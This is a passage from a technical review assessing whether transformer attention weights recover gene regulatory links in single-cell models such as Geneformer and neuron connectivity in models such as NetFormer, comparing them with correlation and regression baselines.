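| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leukaemia cells, genes turned down | 0.704 | 0.703 | 0.895 | −0.0004 |
| Retinal cells, genes turned down | 0.748 | 0.658 | 0.942 | +0.0001 |
| Leukaemia cells, genes turned up | 0.55 | 0.65 | not reported | not reported |

Predictions based only on each gene's variance scored 0.88 in the leukaemia cells. The predicted value for a gene is the same whichever other gene the experimenters turned down, so all rows of the graph's adjacency matrix are identical. The method does well because changes are easier to detect in some genes than in others.

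Attention's lead over correlation in the retinal cells appears to have the same cause. When Kendiukhov compared responding genes with non-responding genes of similar expression in these cells, the scores for attention and correlation fell to 0.57 and 0.56.

The test could have missed real pairwise information, so Kendiukhov checked it on simulated cells with a planted network. In the simulation, adding pairwise scores raised the ROC AUC by 0.45 to 0.52. But the simulation removed differences in variance between genes, which made the pairwise signal unusually easy to see. Even so, the leukaemia data, with 559,720 pairs, were large enough to detect a gain of 0.005. A few direct links could still exist in the leukaemia data with effects too weak to change the overall score.

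Disabling the 50 Geneformer heads that agreed best with TRRUST barely changed the perturbation score (0.701 against 0.704), while disabling 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697. Kendiukhov concludes that the apparently regulatory heads are not especially important. However, this result is hard to interpret because 0.704 is the score of layer 13, and the edges may always have come from that layer. If so, changes to later layers could not affect them, and the heads that agree with TRRUST tend to be in late layers. This would also explain why disabling all of layer 14 left the score exactly the same.

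### Choosing layers, heads and cells

*Towards Universal Gene Regulatory Network Inference* (2026) defends these models, arguing that raw attention is too simple a way to extract what they have learned about regulation. It proposes perturbing the input values and following gradients instead. The brain data give some support to its criticism of raw attention. Averaged over all 18 Geneformer layers, attention had a ROC AUC of 0.543 against the curated links, but layer 13 alone reached 0.694.

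The best layer did not carry over between experiments. When Kendiukhov used cross-validation to select a layer on the leukaemia data, layer 15 was selected every time and beat correlation by 0.04. The same layer did worse than correlation in the experiments that increased gene activity.

Selecting attention heads requires known links. Kalfon and colleagues chose heads using half of OmniPath and one cell type per dataset, then applied them to the other cell types. This split keeps the selection from simply memorising the tested links, but a head that favours well-studied transcription factors would score well on both halves. *InfoSEM* (2025) guards against this problem in trained methods by including two baselines that use no expression data. One predicts a link from the identities of the two genes, and the other fills in the missing entries of a partly known adjacency matrix.

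A better test ranks the possible targets of each transcription factor separately, so that popular factors gain no advantage. Kendiukhov did this for nine factors whose listed links include a direction of effect (activation or repression). Attention in layer 17 scored 0.67 on average and was above chance for all nine. This is the clearest evidence in the study that attention tracks some real regulation, but nine factors is a small sample, and popular target genes could still inflate the scores.

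Averaging over mixed cells also weakens the readout, because cell type acts as an unmeasured common cause. Suppose two cell types are equally common, and two genes vary independently within each type with variance 1. If both genes have a mean of 0 in one type and 2 in the other, their correlation across all cells is 0.5, although neither affects the other.

Kendiukhov's remedy is to group similar cells, score each pair within every group and then combine the scores. This reportedly improved recovery of curated links by up to 1.85 times. But the method as described scores pairs by rank correlation, not attention. When Kendiukhov applied the same approach to Geneformer's attention maps, the largest gain in any layer was 0.06, and the best layer, 13, gained nothing.

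There is less evidence for fine-tuning. The review *Advancing bioinformatics with language models* gives the example of scGPT fine-tuned on perturbation data. It compares attention between cells in which a transcription factor is repressed and control cells, and lists the 20 most affected genes. Some of these genes are known targets of the factor BHLHE40. This is one example without a baseline, so it does not show whether correlation would have picked the same genes.

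### Simulated neurons

Neurons send brief electrical pulses, called spikes, through connections called synapses, which either excite or inhibit the receiving neuron. Neuroscientists often infer connections from recorded activity with Granger causality. Neuron i Granger-causes neuron j if the pasts of i and j together predict j's future better than j's past alone. The usual test fits a linear regression of each neuron on the pasts of all the others, which removes indirect links if the recording includes every neuron.

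In *Attention for Causal Relationship Discovery from Biological Neural Dynamics*, Lu, Tabassum and colleagues (2023) compared attention with this regression. Their model, Causalformer, uses one token for each time step of each neuron. The encoder lets a neuron attend only to its own history, so no token combines data from several neurons. A later attention module lets each neuron's future draw on every neuron's past, and the graph comes from this module's weights.

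Lu and colleagues simulated 160 random networks of 5 to 40 neurons, with realistic spiking and known connections. They trained ten models per network from different random starts and averaged their attention maps, because the weights usually differed between starts. Attention performed as well as the linear regression on networks of 5 and 10 neurons and clearly outperformed it on networks of 20 and 40. They suggest that larger networks behave more nonlinearly, which the regression cannot fit.

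The absolute scores may be inflated. The team set the diagonal of both matrices to zero, since no neuron connects to itself. If the ROC AUC included those entries, every method got them right automatically, and random guessing on the other entries would score about 0.78 in a network of five neurons with 80% of possible connections present. Both methods had the same advantage, so the comparison between them is still fair, but it leaves out plain correlation and ignores whether a connection excites or inhibits.

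Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *NetFormer*, removed the softmax. Neurons have different numbers and strengths of inputs, so weights that sum to 1 make little biological sense. Each neuron becomes one token that contains its recent activity and a trained identity vector, and the score matrix A = QKᵀ directly updates the current activity x:

x(t+1) = x(t) + A x(t)

Suppose the real network follows x(t+1) = x(t) + δ f(W x(t)), where W holds the connection strengths, δ is the time step and f is an S-shaped function with f(0) = 0. For small inputs, f(z) is close to f′(0)z, so A can approximate δ f′(0) W. The attention weights are then proportional to the connections, including their signs. The values are the neurons' activity itself, so a large weight on a short value vector is not a hidden problem either. The match is only approximate for large inputs, and at a single time step many matrices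 A give the same prediction. To narrow the choice, the model uses the same query and key matrices at every time step.

The team tested this on 200 simulated neurons whose connection strengths were based on laboratory measurements. The next table shows the Pearson correlation between inferred and reference connections, along with results for a real recording.

| Method | Simulation, individual connections | Mouse recording, averages by cell type |
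| --- | --- | --- |
| NetFormer | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Linear regression | 0.82 | −0.40 |
| Recurrent network (tanh) | 0.91 | −0.40 |
| Correlation with a one-step delay | 0.82 | −0.02 |
| Transfer entropy | 0.60 | 0.08 |

The recurrent network has the same equation as the simulation, so its score there is an upper limit. A delayed correlation came within 0.05 of attention, and with a different nonlinearity in the simulation, the two were almost equal (0.83 each). Attention therefore added little to correlation in these simulations. NetFormer's lead over a Granger test was much larger, with a ROC AUC of 0.92 against 0.59 in the second simulation, but that test was applied to two neurons at a time and could not remove indirect links.

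NetFormer has a clearer advantage when connections change with activity. In two small simulated systems, its weights followed the true ones almost perfectly over time, which a fixed regression matrix cannot do. With spiking neurons and synapses that strengthen or weaken, it could not recover the strength of individual synapses at each moment. After heavy smoothing, the median correlation between the inferred and true trends was 0.61.

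### A mouse's visual cortex

The mouse recording covers 2,481 neurons from one animal, over six sessions of about 500 neurons each. Nobody knows how these particular neurons connect, so Lu and colleagues averaged the weights by cell type and compared the averages with separate experiments, in which researchers stimulated one neuron and measured the response of another. There are one excitatory and three inhibitory types, so the reference is a table of 16 numbers.

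NetFormer's correlation of 0.78 with this table is the strongest result for attention on real neurons, far above every baseline. But agreement on 16 averages is weak evidence about individual connections. The excitatory type should have positive effects and the inhibitory types negative ones, so a map that learned only the sign of each type would agree well with the table. The team also tried several replacements for the softmax but kept none, because the plain scores gave the best results on the mouse data. If they judged this by agreement with the same table, the correlation is somewhat inflated.

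The recording also has only 4.3 frames per second, so each frame lasts about 230 milliseconds, while a spike usually affects the next neuron within a few milliseconds. Most direct effects therefore happen within a frame, which violates the forecasting theorem's assumption of no instantaneous effects. A weight may reflect the combined influence of many paths, or an input that both neurons share. Agreement at the level of cell types is compatible with either explanation.

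It remains unsettled whether attention weights should be normalised. *POCO* (2025) extended NetFormer to multi-step forecasts, but training was unstable until a softmax was restored. Softmax weights cannot be negative, so they cannot show inhibition.

*Latent Graph Learning in Generative Models of Neural Signals* (2025) keeps the softmax in a model whose tokens are single spikes, and corrects the readout instead. It divides the total attention from neuron i to neuron j by the number of times i could have attended to j, because otherwise neurons that spike often would look like hubs. If every weight is 0.01, for example, a neuron with 20 earlier spikes receives 0.20 in total and one with 2 receives 0.02, but both score 0.01 after the division.

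### Neurons outside the recording

An unrecorded neuron that sends input to two recorded ones can produce a false edge between them, as hidden variables do in simulated time series. Lu and colleagues hid half of the 200 simulated neurons and found that NetFormer recovered the connections among the rest almost as well as with all of them visible. This is encouraging, but plain delayed correlation also worked in this simulation, which suggests that indirect and shared effects were weak there.

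They also simulated 100 neurons with connections of increasing strength. The attention map matched the wiring poorly when connections were strong, because the neurons fired in synchrony, though it still did better than correlation. It also matched poorly when connections were weak, because noise dominated the activity. All the neurons were observed in this test, so hidden inputs would make the task harder. The team lists partial observation among NetFormer's main limitations.

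One way to account for unrecorded neurons is to add them to the model as extra nodes. *Self-Supervised Discovery of Neural Circuits in Spatially Patterned Neural Responses* (2025) does this in a graph neural network that predicts spikes. In simulations of a ring-shaped circuit, the model removed spurious correlations better than standard baselines, even with incomplete recordings. On recordings from mouse neurons that track head direction, the connections it inferred matched theoretical predictions for such circuits, but there was no measured wiring to check them against.
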